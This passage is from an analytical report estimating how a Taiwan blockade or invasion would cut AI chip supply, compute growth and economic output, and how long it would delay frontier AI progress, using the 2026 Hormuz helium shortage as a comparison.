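Amkor's plant, due to open in early 2028, may only partly close the gap. According to 聯合新聞網, Amkor and the Taiwanese firm SPIL would help with the later stage of CoWoS in Arizona, mounting the assembly on its base, while TSMC's own plant would do the bonding. If so, complete CoWoS packaging would not be possible in Arizona until TSMC's plant opens in about 2029. Amkor might do more than this under a 10-year agreement, announced in June 2026, for TSMC to buy advanced packaging and testing from it in Arizona. The companies did not say which stages or how many chips the agreement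 covers.

Intel's packaging is the most promising alternative before then. Nvidia would have to modify chips it designed for CoWoS, and Intel would need time to expand its capacity.

Waiting for a US packaging plant would delay Arizona's output but not waste all of it. Finished dies can be stored, so if a blockade began in 2027, TSMC could keep making wafers in Arizona and package the dies once a plant was ready. The first AI chips made entirely in the US might then arrive many at once. But for a year or two before that, the Arizona fab would add very little to the world's supply of usable AI chips.

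### How long replacement would take

Published estimates of the recovery range from 20 months to 15 years. The spread is so wide mainly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | Where it comes from | What would take this long |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months | A report cited in *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* | Other firms catching up with TSMC |
| 2 to 3 years | TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, in Stratechery | Building one fab in peacetime |
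| About 10 years | Cancian | Building comparable fabs outside Taiwan |
| About 15 years | A 2022 discussion cited in *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* | A period of global chip output at the level of the early 2000s |

The LessWrong post doesn't state the assumptions behind the 20-month figure, so the figure is hard to judge. TSMC itself needs more than 20 months to build a fab, so the figure can't be an estimate of how long rivals would take to replace TSMC's volume with new plants. It is more believable as an estimate of when they could match TSMC's technology, especially now that Samsung and Intel sell 2-nanometre products.

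The 15-year estimate is a worst case from specialists in chip policy. They assumed that the world would lose Taiwan's whole chip industry, including its makers of specialised materials, and that Samsung and Intel couldn't produce chips without those materials. They also assumed that much of the engineers' knowledge would be lost and that rebuilding would cost trillions of dollars. The estimate is out of date in one important way, because TSMC had no working fab in Arizona in 2022 and now has one with good yields and a second on the way. The fall to early-2000s output also seems too pessimistic, because it would require many fabs in South Korea, Japan, China and the United States to stop as well.

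Cancian's figure of a decade comes from a background chapter on the world economy, not from the war games, and he doesn't break it down. It might be about right for replacing TSMC's full volume, but it is too long for getting some AI chips from elsewhere.

A better estimate comes from looking at buildings, machines and staff separately. The buildings are the easiest to predict. Wei says a new fab takes two to three years, though TSMC's first Arizona fab took over four, from its announcement in 2020 to volume production in late 2024. Fabs that TSMC has already started would be ready sooner. More money doesn't shorten the wait much. TSMC planned to raise its investment from $41 billion in 2025 to between $52 billion and $56 billion in 2026, and Wei expected this to add almost nothing to supply in 2026 and only a little in 2027.

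The schedule for the second Arizona fab suggests that a finished building can start producing chips within a year if the machines are available. After a war, the machines might not be available, because TSMC, Samsung and Intel would all want EUV machines at once. ASML would have to expand production before it could supply them all, and its production depends on hundreds of suppliers. Governments might also argue over who should get the first machines.

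The biggest unknown is what would happen to TSMC's staff in Taiwan. TSMC employs more than 3,500 people in Arizona, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026), so some of its expertise would survive whatever happened in Taiwan. But its most experienced engineers are mostly in Taiwan, and its foreign fabs rely on them when something goes wrong. If several thousand of them reached the United States or Japan, the new fabs could probably produce good chips soon after the machines arrived. If they were dead, trapped or working under occupation, other engineers would have to rediscover much of what they knew, which could add years to the delay.

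If an invasion destroyed Taiwan's fabs in 2028, AI chip production in the first year might be limited to the dies Arizona could make and the packaging available outside Taiwan. In the second and third years, TSMC's packaging plant and its third and fourth Arizona fabs might add much more, and the first redesigned chips could come from Samsung and Intel. Taiwan's economics ministry expects the United States to have only 20% of advanced capacity in 2036 under current plans, so even an emergency programme that built several times faster would probably need at least five years to replace Taiwan's full share.

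Five to ten years therefore seems a reasonable estimate for regaining pre-war production, but the lower end depends on the engineers getting out of Taiwan and ASML expanding quickly. Reaching the level production would have hit without a war would take longer. If output would otherwise have doubled in five years, a return to pre-war production by then would still leave the world making half as many chips as expected.

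## What have recent supply shocks done to AI chips?

No country or company has yet had to replace Taiwan's fabs, but chipmakers have lost large shares of other supplies in recent years. AI chip production held up well through these shortages, mostly because AI chipmakers could pay more than other buyers for the remaining supply. The best test is the war in Iran, which in 2026 cut off about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas (LNG) and a third of its helium.

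### The closure of Hormuz

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Most shipping then stopped through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. For chipmakers, the main loss was helium from Qatar, which extracts it as a by-product of natural gas. Qatar produced about 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres of helium in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. Fabs use helium to cool wafers and machines, carry reactive chemicals and find leaks in vacuum chambers, and they have no practical substitute for it.

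Taiwan looked badly exposed. It bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases, the group that includes helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). It also had only 11 days of LNG in reserve. In March, the Tom's Hardware article *Global chip supply chain under threat as US-Iran conflict enters third week* reported that Taiwan had already secured gas until the middle of May, although its headline described the closure as "days away from crippling Taiwan's semiconductor industry".

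The shock lasted much longer than that. A ceasefire in April and a second agreement in June failed to restore normal shipping, and American strikes resumed on 8 July. Qatar loaded 2.7 million tonnes of LNG in October, down from almost 6.2 million in February, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Hormuz LNG traffic hits highest in October since Iran war began*. Qatar also said that Iranian strikes on its main gas complex had cut its yearly helium exports by 14% and that repairs could take up to five years, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI*.

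### Why Epoch AI expected production to hold

In April, Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) predicted that AI chip production would probably continue even if the strait stayed closed for many more months. The main reason was that making AI chips is so profitable.

TSMC used 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 8% of Taiwan's consumption. Epoch AI estimated the bill at $3 billion, or under 3% of TSMC's revenue that year. (It was probably slightly over 3%, since revenue was about $90 billion, but this makes no difference to the argument.) If electricity costs a share θ of revenue and operating profit is a share m, and nothing else changes, the profit disappears when the price of power reaches this multiple of its old level:

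1 + m/θ

With θ at 3% and m at 50%, the multiple is almost 18. Gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen by about 70% when Epoch AI published its forecast. Even if TSMC's power price had risen by as much, the extra cost would have been about 2% of its revenue.

TSMC could also pass costs on to Nvidia, which has even more room to absorb them. In Epoch AI's example, Nvidia pays its suppliers $10,000 for a chip that it sells for $40,000, and TSMC spends perhaps $5,000 making it. An input could become several times more expensive before anyone in this chain had a reason to stop production.

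Epoch AI was less confident about helium but expected chipmakers to outbid other users. Estimates of the semiconductor industry's share of world helium use range from 20% to 24%. Suppose chipmakers need 22 of every 100 units and still buy all 22 after a third of the supply disappears. Everyone else would then get 45 units instead of 78, a cut of about 42%. Every fab would have enough helium, but the shortage would be very bad for laboratories and some hospitals.

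Governments can ration power in an emergency, so price alone doesn't determine who gets it. Epoch AI thought that Taiwan and South Korea would cut power to other businesses before chip fabs, and that the United States would help Taiwan find gas if chip production were in danger. It was more worried about data centres planned in Europe and Asia, where higher energy costs might stop some projects, and most worried about investment from the Gulf states.

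### What happened by late 2026

TSMC's third-quarter revenue was $46.72 billion, 41.2% more than a year earlier and above the company's own forecast, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Dünya's *TSMC kârda rekor kırdı* reported that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose to 66.4% from 59.5% a year earlier. The margin fell slightly from the second quarter, which TSMC blamed on the start-up costs of its 2-nanometre process.

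NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, up 110% from a year earlier. Newer chips cost more, but higher prices are unlikely to explain all of that growth, so NVIDIA probably sold more chips too.

The war may still have hurt chipmakers. The helium shortage was already months old when TSMC made the forecast it later beat, so the forecast may have allowed for it, and TSMC might have sold even more without the war. But any loss was small enough for growth in AI demand to hide it.

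TSMC's results only loosely fit some analysts' expectation that chipmakers would protect AI chips by delaying chips for phones and computers. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, rose from 57% to 68% of TSMC's revenue in a year, while phones fell from 30% to 21%. But total revenue grew so much that phone revenue still rose by about 6% in Taiwan dollars. AI chips accounted for most of the growth, and might well have done so without a war.

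Other helium users fared worse. Spot prices had tripled by October, according to CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues*, and one supplier offered a University of Chicago laboratory half the helium the lab had used the year before. Polar Semiconductor, a small chipmaker in Minnesota, also faced rationing from one of its three suppliers. In November, Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) that she had not heard of any company shutting a plant.

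Asian chipmakers turned to the United States, whose helium exports rose by 70%. *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026) reported that by July the country was the leading source of helium and similar gases for all three. A former executive at the gas supplier Air Liquide told CBS News that chip industries in countries such as South Korea and Taiwan had traditionally approved only two sources of helium, Qatar and Exxon in the United States. Chipmakers got through the loss of Qatari supply, but they might not get through losing both sources. Most American helium comes from a single facility in Wyoming, so an accident there during the war could have left fabs searching for gas that they had never tested.

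### Data centres and Gulf money

The forecast for data centres is harder to check. Epoch AI thought that smaller cloud companies might struggle with higher energy costs, since some already had weak finances. Yet Nvidia's sales to the group of customers that includes them rose by 195% in a year to $47.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The buildout as a whole clearly didn't stall, but these sales aren't broken down by region, so companies may have cancelled projects in Europe or Asia and built in the United States instead.

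During the war, Iran attacked Amazon and Oracle facilities in the Gulf and threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a data centre under construction for OpenAI. The first stage of Stargate UAE is planned to exceed 1 gigawatt, with an eventual goal of 5 gigawatts. Epoch AI doubted that the region would ever have hosted more than about 10% of the world's AI data centres, partly because its economies, electricity supply and workforce are small.

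The loss of Gulf funding could matter more. Gulf investments in AI reportedly total $300 billion, and oil and gas pay for most of them. QatarEnergy, the state gas company, estimated its losses from the Iranian attacks at $20 billion a year, according to UA.News' *31 LNG tankers passed through Hormuz in October*. But Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates said in March that they didn't plan to change their investment strategies. Their wealth funds could also sell other assets to keep paying for AI.

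Even a sharp fall in Gulf investment would probably be manageable. Epoch AI estimates that Gulf investors put tens of billions of dollars a year into AI, and it expects total AI capital spending to pass $1 trillion a year soon. If Gulf investors withdrew $25 billion, the industry would lose about 2.5% of that total. The effect would be larger for developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which rely on outside investors more than Google or Microsoft do. Gulf investment could have fallen despite record chip sales, because other investors could have replaced the money.

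### Other shortages since 2020

The Hormuz shock was unusual because it threatened Taiwan's supplies of energy and materials at the same time. Most other recent shortages affected cheaper chips much more than AI chips.

| Episode | What ran short | How long it lasted | How firms adapted | Effect on AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip shortage, 2020–22 | Many kinds of chips, especially older types; carmakers built millions fewer vehicles than planned | About two years | Longer contracts, redesigned products, missing features | Sales kept growing quickly |
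| Ukrainian neon, 2022 | Roughly half the world's chip-grade neon | About a year | Stocks, recycling, suppliers in China and South Korea | No known stoppage |
| Chinese rare-earth controls, 2025 | Several metals and the magnets made from them; China refines most of the world's supply | Worst for a few months, though licensing continued | Stocks, export licences, a trade truce | No known stoppage |
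| Nexperia dispute, 2025 | Simple chips, mainly for cars | Worst for about six weeks | Stocks, substitutes, Chinese export exemptions | Almost none |
| Memory shortage, 2026 | Memory for AI, computers and phones | Began in late 2025 and continued through 2026 | Multiyear contracts, higher prices | AI buyers came first but had to commit far more money |

During the 2020–22 chip shortage, carmakers that had cancelled orders early in the pandemic found that chipmakers had promised the capacity to electronics companies. The chips carmakers needed were cheap and used old processes, so chipmakers had little reason to build new fabs for them. Nvidia's data-centre revenue still grew by more than half in the year to January 2022.

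Neon is a closer comparison for helium. Chipmakers use it in the lasers of older lithography machines, which even leading-edge fabs need for many layers of a chip. When Russia invaded Ukraine, two major Ukrainian suppliers stopped production and prices rose many times over. But neon costs very little per chip, and many chipmakers had prepared after an earlier price spike in 2014.

China's rare-earth controls are a weaker test of how supply shocks affect AI chips. In 2025, they caused a magnet shortage that stopped some car production. That October, China also announced wider rules that would have required case-by-case approval for materials used in advanced chips. It suspended them within weeks as part of a truce with the United States, so AI chipmakers never faced them for long.

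Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, makes chips that often cost only a few cents. After the Dutch government took control of the company in autumn 2025, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant. Nexperia made many of its wafers in Europe but packaged about 70% of its output in China, so it still had wafers but couldn't package enough of them. TSMC's Arizona fab would have the same problem if it lost access to packaging in Taiwan. Carmakers would have paid a hundred times the usual price for Nexperia's chips, but they couldn't switch to other chips quickly because testing and approving a replacement part takes months.

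The memory shortage differs from the other supply shocks because AI demand is its main cause. Memory makers have moved production towards AI customers, which has made ordinary computer memory much more expensive. Samsung forecast that its third-quarter operating profit would rise by more than 780%, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026).

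Nvidia has responded by outbidding other buyers. Its commitments to buy supplies and reserve production capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, and it attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory deals. Few phone or computer makers could commit that much. Even so, Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the next quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026), and expensive memory is a plausible reason.

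### When bidding fails

Outbidding other buyers protects AI chip production only if the remaining supply is larger than what production requires and sellers can deliver it. Helium met both conditions because two-thirds of the supply remained, chipmaking needed less than a quarter of the original total, and ships could still carry American helium to Asia.

If Taiwan stopped producing chips, leading-edge production would fail the first condition. Suppose AI chips used 40 of every 100 units of the world's leading-edge capacity, and a war removed 85 of those 100. Even if AI companies bought everything left, they would have 15 units, over 60% less than before. Governments released 400 million barrels of oil from emergency reserves to soften the Hormuz shock, but Mint points out that no such reserve exists for semiconductors. Building one would be difficult because AI chips become outdated within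 a few years and AI companies want to use every chip as soon as they get it.

A blockade would fail the second condition. During the Hormuz closure, Taiwan could replace Qatari gas because tankers from other countries could still reach its ports. If Chinese ships surrounded the island and its gas reserve were still as small, TSMC could run out of power even if it offered twenty times the usual price for gas. TSMC's profits also wouldn't let it replace a destroyed fab quickly.

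## How much computing power would be left, and who could pay for more?

If Taiwan stopped making AI chips, the world would keep nearly all the compute it already had but lose most of the growth it expected. After two years with little new supply, AI companies might have less than a fifth of the compute they would otherwise have. Spending more wouldn't fix the shortage at first, because there would be few chips to buy, but a financial crash could slow the recovery.

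### The installed stock

Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Probably only 12 million to 16 million were in use by then, because new chips take time to reach data centres and start running.

The stock is much larger now. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the compute added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. If the whole stock also grew 2.5-fold in 2026, it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which helps Google produce its TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents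 of them in the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of what the whole industry had sold by December 2025.

Most of this compute is far from Taiwan. About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, known as hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google alone owned about a quarter.

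Frontier AI developers often don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the largest developers were using in December 2025, whoever owned it.

| Developer | Best estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
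| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% to 51% of the compute running at the time. Much of the rest is used to choose which advertisements and social media posts to show, run smaller companies' models, or generate images and video.

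### How quickly a gap would open

A simplified calculation, which is not a forecast, shows why a halt in chip production would matter so much even though existing chips would keep working.

Set the stock of compute at 1 and let it grow 2.5 times a year. It reaches 6.25 after two years. A year ago it was 0.4, so the past year's additions were 0.6. If a war cuts yearly output to a fraction f of those additions and holds it there for T years, the stock as a share of its old trend is:

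(1 + 0.6 × f × T) / 2.5^T

If chip output falls to a tenth, the stock of computing power after two years is 1.12 times its starting level, or 18% of trend. If output falls by half, the stock is 1.6 times its starting level, or 26% of trend.

| Yearly output, compared with the year before the war | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| A tenth | 42% | 18% | 8% |
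| Half | 52% | 26% | 12% |
| The same | 64% | 35% | 18% |

Even if chipmakers matched their best year ever, compute would fall to about a third of its trend level within two years. Most of the gap comes from lost growth. Saving some production would still help a lot, since keeping half of the old output would leave 43% more compute after two years than keeping a tenth.

A blockade could do lasting damage in the same way. If it stopped new chips for eight months, and production then resumed at its earlier level and growth rate, the stock would stay at about 54% of trend. This is probably too pessimistic, because fabs and packaging plants outside Taiwan would keep expanding during the blockade, and TSMC's customers would pay TSMC a lot to catch up.

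The trend may also be too steep. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts these companies' investment at $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, and shows it staying near that level until 2030. If chip spending followed this path from the start of 2027 and computation per dollar kept rising about 30% a year, the stock would reach about 3.7 after two years instead of 6.25. A cut to a tenth of the old output would then leave the world with about 30% of trend, and a cut to half would leave it with 44%. The shortfall from trend is smaller mainly because compute would have grown more slowly even without a war.

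### Old chips, chips in transit and better software

The calculation assumes that chips last forever. Epoch AI estimates that a typical chip lasts three to six years. Retirements hardly matter while production continues, because so much of the stock is new, but they would matter more if it stopped. After years of 2.5-fold annual growth, the working stock would shrink by more than a third within two years of a halt if every chip lasted exactly three years, but by only about 2% if every chip lasted six.

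The loss would probably be closer to 2%. Owners have a reason to replace working chips when newer ones can do more with the same space and electricity, but not if they can't get newer ones. Technicians could also take parts from broken servers to repair others.

Chips already delivered but not yet running would help for a few months. At the end of 2025, these amounted to 4 million to 8 million H100-equivalents. If production had stopped then, running compute could still have risen by 25% to 67% as data centres installed them. This gain would happen only once, and the calculation already includes it if the starting stock is all the chips sold. Some of these chips might also be stuck in Taiwan. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that chip sellers often record a sale when they deliver to a server assembler, and some assemblers are in Taiwan. Unsold chips in the sellers' own warehouses would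 add to the 4 million to 8 million.

Better software would let the remaining chips do more. Engineers keep finding ways to run models with less computation, such as storing a model's numbers less precisely or processing many users' requests together. If these methods halved the compute needed for each answer every year, then after two years a stock of chips 1.12 times the original could produce about 4.5 times as many answers as the original stock did. With normal chip production, it could have produced 25 times as many. The shortfall would still be 82%, but users would see AI services growing.

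A halt in chip production would, however, stop some recent gains in running models. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6 times. The capacity measure includes the effects of chips' memory and the links between them, so the extra growth came from better hardware. A count in H100-equivalents therefore understates how much a halt would affect running agents.

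### Moving compute to where it matters most

AI companies could also change how they use the chips they have. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and development, including training, and about half for inference (running finished models for users). Anthropic spent most of its compute budget that year on research and training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research and development compute for experiments and other research rather than final training runs.

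A company that splits its compute evenly between research and inference could double its research compute by cutting off all its customers. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, so doubling equals only six months of its normal growth. Cutting off customers would also end the revenue the company needs to rent its chips. Moving a fifth of inference compute to research is more realistic and would increase research compute by 20%. OpenAI has around a billion users, many of whom pay nothing, so it could free up this much by limiting free use without losing many paying customers.

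Frontier developers could also get large amounts of compute from other users, even direct competitors, if they offered enough money. In 2026, SpaceXAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than double its reported cloud bill for 2025.

Reallocating existing compute could help only to a limited extent. Suppose the five largest developers raised their share of the world's running compute from 40% to 80% and used all of it for research instead of half. Their research compute would quadruple, which equals one year's growth at OpenAI's recent pace. No company would get close to this, because the developers would have no revenue and almost everyone else would have to give up AI.

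Contracts would also limit who could get more compute. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long-term contracts, which would protect it from sudden price rises and stop rivals from outbidding it. Some of the compute that runs OpenAI's and Anthropic's models belongs to cloud services that sell access to those models, and the developers may be unable to move it to research. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves Anthropic and others. When its contracts with outside customers ended, Google could keep the chips for DeepMind, so in a long shortage, owning chips would be much safer than renting them.

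Compute spread over many sites is less useful for one large training run than for running experiments or serving customers, which companies can divide into smaller jobs. Epoch AI expected the largest single site, Colossus 2, to reach about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, around 2% of a world stock of 50 million.

A government could redirect more compute than any company because it could order owners to give up capacity. This would be unusually easy for the US government, since most of the world's AI compute is in the United States and a handful of American companies own it. If it took a fifth of the compute in the country, it would have about 14% of the world's total. OpenAI and Anthropic together used only slightly more than that at the end of 2025.

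### What a war would cost the economy

Buying more compute also requires money, and a war over Taiwan would make the world much poorer. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that a war between the United States and China over the island would cost about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of world output. Vision of Humanity, the website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, puts the cost of a full conflict at $10 trillion. Jacobs reports in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* that a 2022 study by the American chip industry predicted an 11% fall in American output if Taiwan's chips stopped arriving.

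| Source of the estimate | Event | World | United States | China | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics | War, first year | −9.6% | −6.6% | −11% | −40% |
| Bloomberg Economics | Blockade lasting a year | −5.3% | −3.2% | −8.9% | −12.5% |
| Institute for Economics and Peace | Blockade, first year | −2.8% | Not given | About −7% | Nearly −40% |
| 2022 industry study, in Jacobs | Loss of Taiwan's chips | Not given | −11% | Not given | Not given |

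Bloomberg Economics explains its method in the most detail. It adds up three kinds of damage:

- Factories run out of chips. Production in each industry that uses chips falls in line with the chip supply. In a blockade, output of advanced electronics falls by 60% and output of cars and home electronics by 30%. In a war, the falls outside China are 75% and 65%. The model then traces the effects on suppliers, such as metal producers that sell to carmakers.
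- Trade breaks down. In a war, the United States and China stop trading completely, American allies and China put 50% tariffs on each other's goods, and fighting disrupts ports across East Asia.
- Investors panic. The model applies a shock to the VIX, an index of how much investors expect share prices to swing. The wartime shock is about as large as the spike after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

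When an industry is short of chips and also loses exports, the model counts only the larger loss, to avoid counting the same lost output twice. The 40% fall in Taiwan's output is an assumption based on other modern wars.

The result depends heavily on how easily factories can manage without the missing chips. If every industry that needs chips stopped completely, the war would cost more than 15% of world output. Bloomberg Economics' *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*, an earlier version of the analysis, gave 10.2% for a war and 14% for this extreme case, so the estimate has not changed much. The newer model runs every crisis for a full year so that they can be compared, but Bloomberg Economics thinks a war might last only a few months and a blockade would probably end much sooner.

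The estimate that Taiwan would lose 12.5% of its output in a blockade looks much too low. A year with only enough electricity for emergency services, the level in the CSIS calculation, would surely reduce the island's output by more than that. The Institute for Economics and Peace gives a more believable figure, but its article doesn't explain the method behind it.

The 2022 industry study is the hardest to judge. Jacobs describes it as classified, so outsiders can't easily check its assumptions, and chipmakers were asking Congress for subsidies that year. Its estimated loss for the United States, 11%, is also much larger than the 6.6% in Bloomberg's model, even though Bloomberg's war scenario includes a complete end to trade with China. The gap may come mainly from different assumptions about how many factories would stop when a single chip is missing.

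These estimates are a better guide to the wider economy than to AI companies' own losses. Bloomberg Economics assumes that losing Taiwan would remove 62% of the most advanced logic chips, but the share of AI chips that depends on Taiwan is higher. It also warns that a collapse in AI investment, which its model leaves out, could make American losses worse.

### Would AI investment collapse?

AI investment already looks stretched. Epoch AI found that from mid-2023 to early 2026, the hyperscalers' capital spending grew about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before investment, grew about 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already passed that point, while Microsoft would not reach it until about the third quarter of 2028.

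Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell to $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026 from about $26 billion a year earlier, according to The Next Web (2026). The companies have started to rely more on outside money. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout from cash* reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon sold bonds. FactSet (2026) also reports large leasing deals. A war would make the spending harder to fund. Share prices would probably crash, lenders would become cautious, and a recession would hurt the advertising and retail sales that pay for much of it.

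But the hyperscalers would also have much less to spend money on. If chip output fell to a tenth and prices tripled, buying every available chip would cost 30% as much as before. Data-centre construction would also slow, because there is little point in finishing a building without chips to put in it. Capital spending would therefore fall sharply even if every company had plenty of cash. All five hyperscalers were still profitable in mid-2026, and those that could cut spending faster than their revenue fell would end up with more cash than before.

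Existing chips might also become more valuable. A chip's rental price normally falls as better chips arrive. An H100 rented for about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024. Suppose an H100 is rented around the clock, starting at $2 an hour, and newer chips improve cost-effectiveness by 30% a year, which lowers the rental price by 23% a year. Over four years, it would earn about $49,000 before electricity and other costs. It would earn about $70,000 if no newer chips arrived and the price stayed at $2, or $140,000 if scarcity doubled the price.

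A recession would reduce demand, which could cancel out this gain. But if chip output fell to a tenth, the stock of compute would be only slightly larger after two years than before the war, so rental prices would have to rise unless demand fell or software let each chip do much more work. Demand was already growing very quickly. Rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026 even though chipmakers were adding record amounts of compute, and Anthropic's annualized revenue tripled in one quarter to $30 billion. A severe recession might stop that growth, but existing chips would become cheap only if much of the growth were reversed.

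Companies that already owned chips or had long contracts for them would benefit. Nvidia would have very little to sell. Companies that had borrowed to build data centres but not yet received their chips would be in the worst position. Developers planned single sites of around 3.5 million H100-equivalents for late 2027 and early 2028, and a war before then could leave their lenders with data centres that had no chips.

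OpenAI and Anthropic could also be in trouble if investors stopped funding their losses. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. But if one of these companies failed, its rented chips would go to another customer, perhaps Google or Microsoft, so the world would have as much compute as before. The failure would still change who leads in AI, and breaking up a good research team could slow progress.

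A financial crash would reduce the supply of compute more in later years than at first. Chipmakers won't pay for new fabs unless they expect customers to buy the chips. If AI companies cancelled orders during the first year of a war, chipmakers might build less capacity, and the shortage could outlast the five to ten years that recovery might otherwise take. Governments could prevent this by committing in advance to buy chips or by paying for fabs themselves, and they would have strong military reasons to do so.

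Lack of money could also be the main problem in a milder crisis. If China announced ship inspections and backed down after a month, TSMC might lose very little production, but investors might still decide that AI companies depend too much on one island. Those companies would then struggle to borrow money for chips, which could slow the growth of compute for a year or more even though chips were available.

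## How long would AI progress be delayed?

A two-year halt in the supply of AI chips would probably delay frontier AI by only 12 to 18 months, because algorithms would keep improving, though more slowly, and companies could move some of their existing chips into training. An invasion that destroyed Taiwan's fabs would disrupt the supply for longer and might delay frontier AI by two or three years. Both estimates depend on how far algorithms can advance without more compute, which researchers still dispute.

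### Effective compute

A developer can build a more capable model by using more compute or by finding better methods. Effective compute combines the two:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a company doubles its compute and finds a method that needs a third as much compute for the same result, its effective compute rises sixfold.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in training compute for the most compute-intensive models at about 5-fold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts growth in effective compute at about 10-fold a year. It multiplies annual gains of about 1.5-fold from better hardware, 2.5-fold from increased investment in hardware, and 3-fold from more efficient algorithms, then rounds the result down from about 11.

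Effective compute provides a way to estimate how long a loss of chips would delay AI progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one number, have risen by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase in training compute. If that continues, a year in which effective compute grows half as much as usual on a logarithmic scale would produce about half a year of normal progress.

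### How fast are algorithms improving?

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same result. Published estimates range from 1.5 to 60 times less.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures time horizons for leading models. The paper takes the growth in time horizons, subtracts the part that extra training compute could explain, and attributes the rest to algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) relies mainly on the cost of running models rather than training them. The highest figure comes from *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper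 on how governments could restrain AI.

| Yearly gain | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times at small scale, 2.5 at the frontier | Compute for pretraining | Gundlach and others, in Cunningham and colleagues |
| 3 times | Compute for pretraining | Ho and others (2024), in Cunningham and colleagues |
| 3.2 times | Compute to run a model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | Gundlach and others, in Tadepalli |
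| 3.5 times | Training compute for a given time horizon | Whitfill and colleagues |
| 6 times | Compute for a given performance in recent models | A 2025 estimate in *From AGI to ASI* |
| 10 times | Training compute, counting every stage | Ho (2026), in Cunningham and colleagues |
| Up to 60 times | Compute for a given capability | *The Closing Window* |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different stages of training. Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, so an estimate limited to it misses improvements in later stages. But coverage doesn't explain the whole spread, because two of the estimates count every stage and still differ, at 3.5 and 10 times a year. The 3.5 estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37 times a year.

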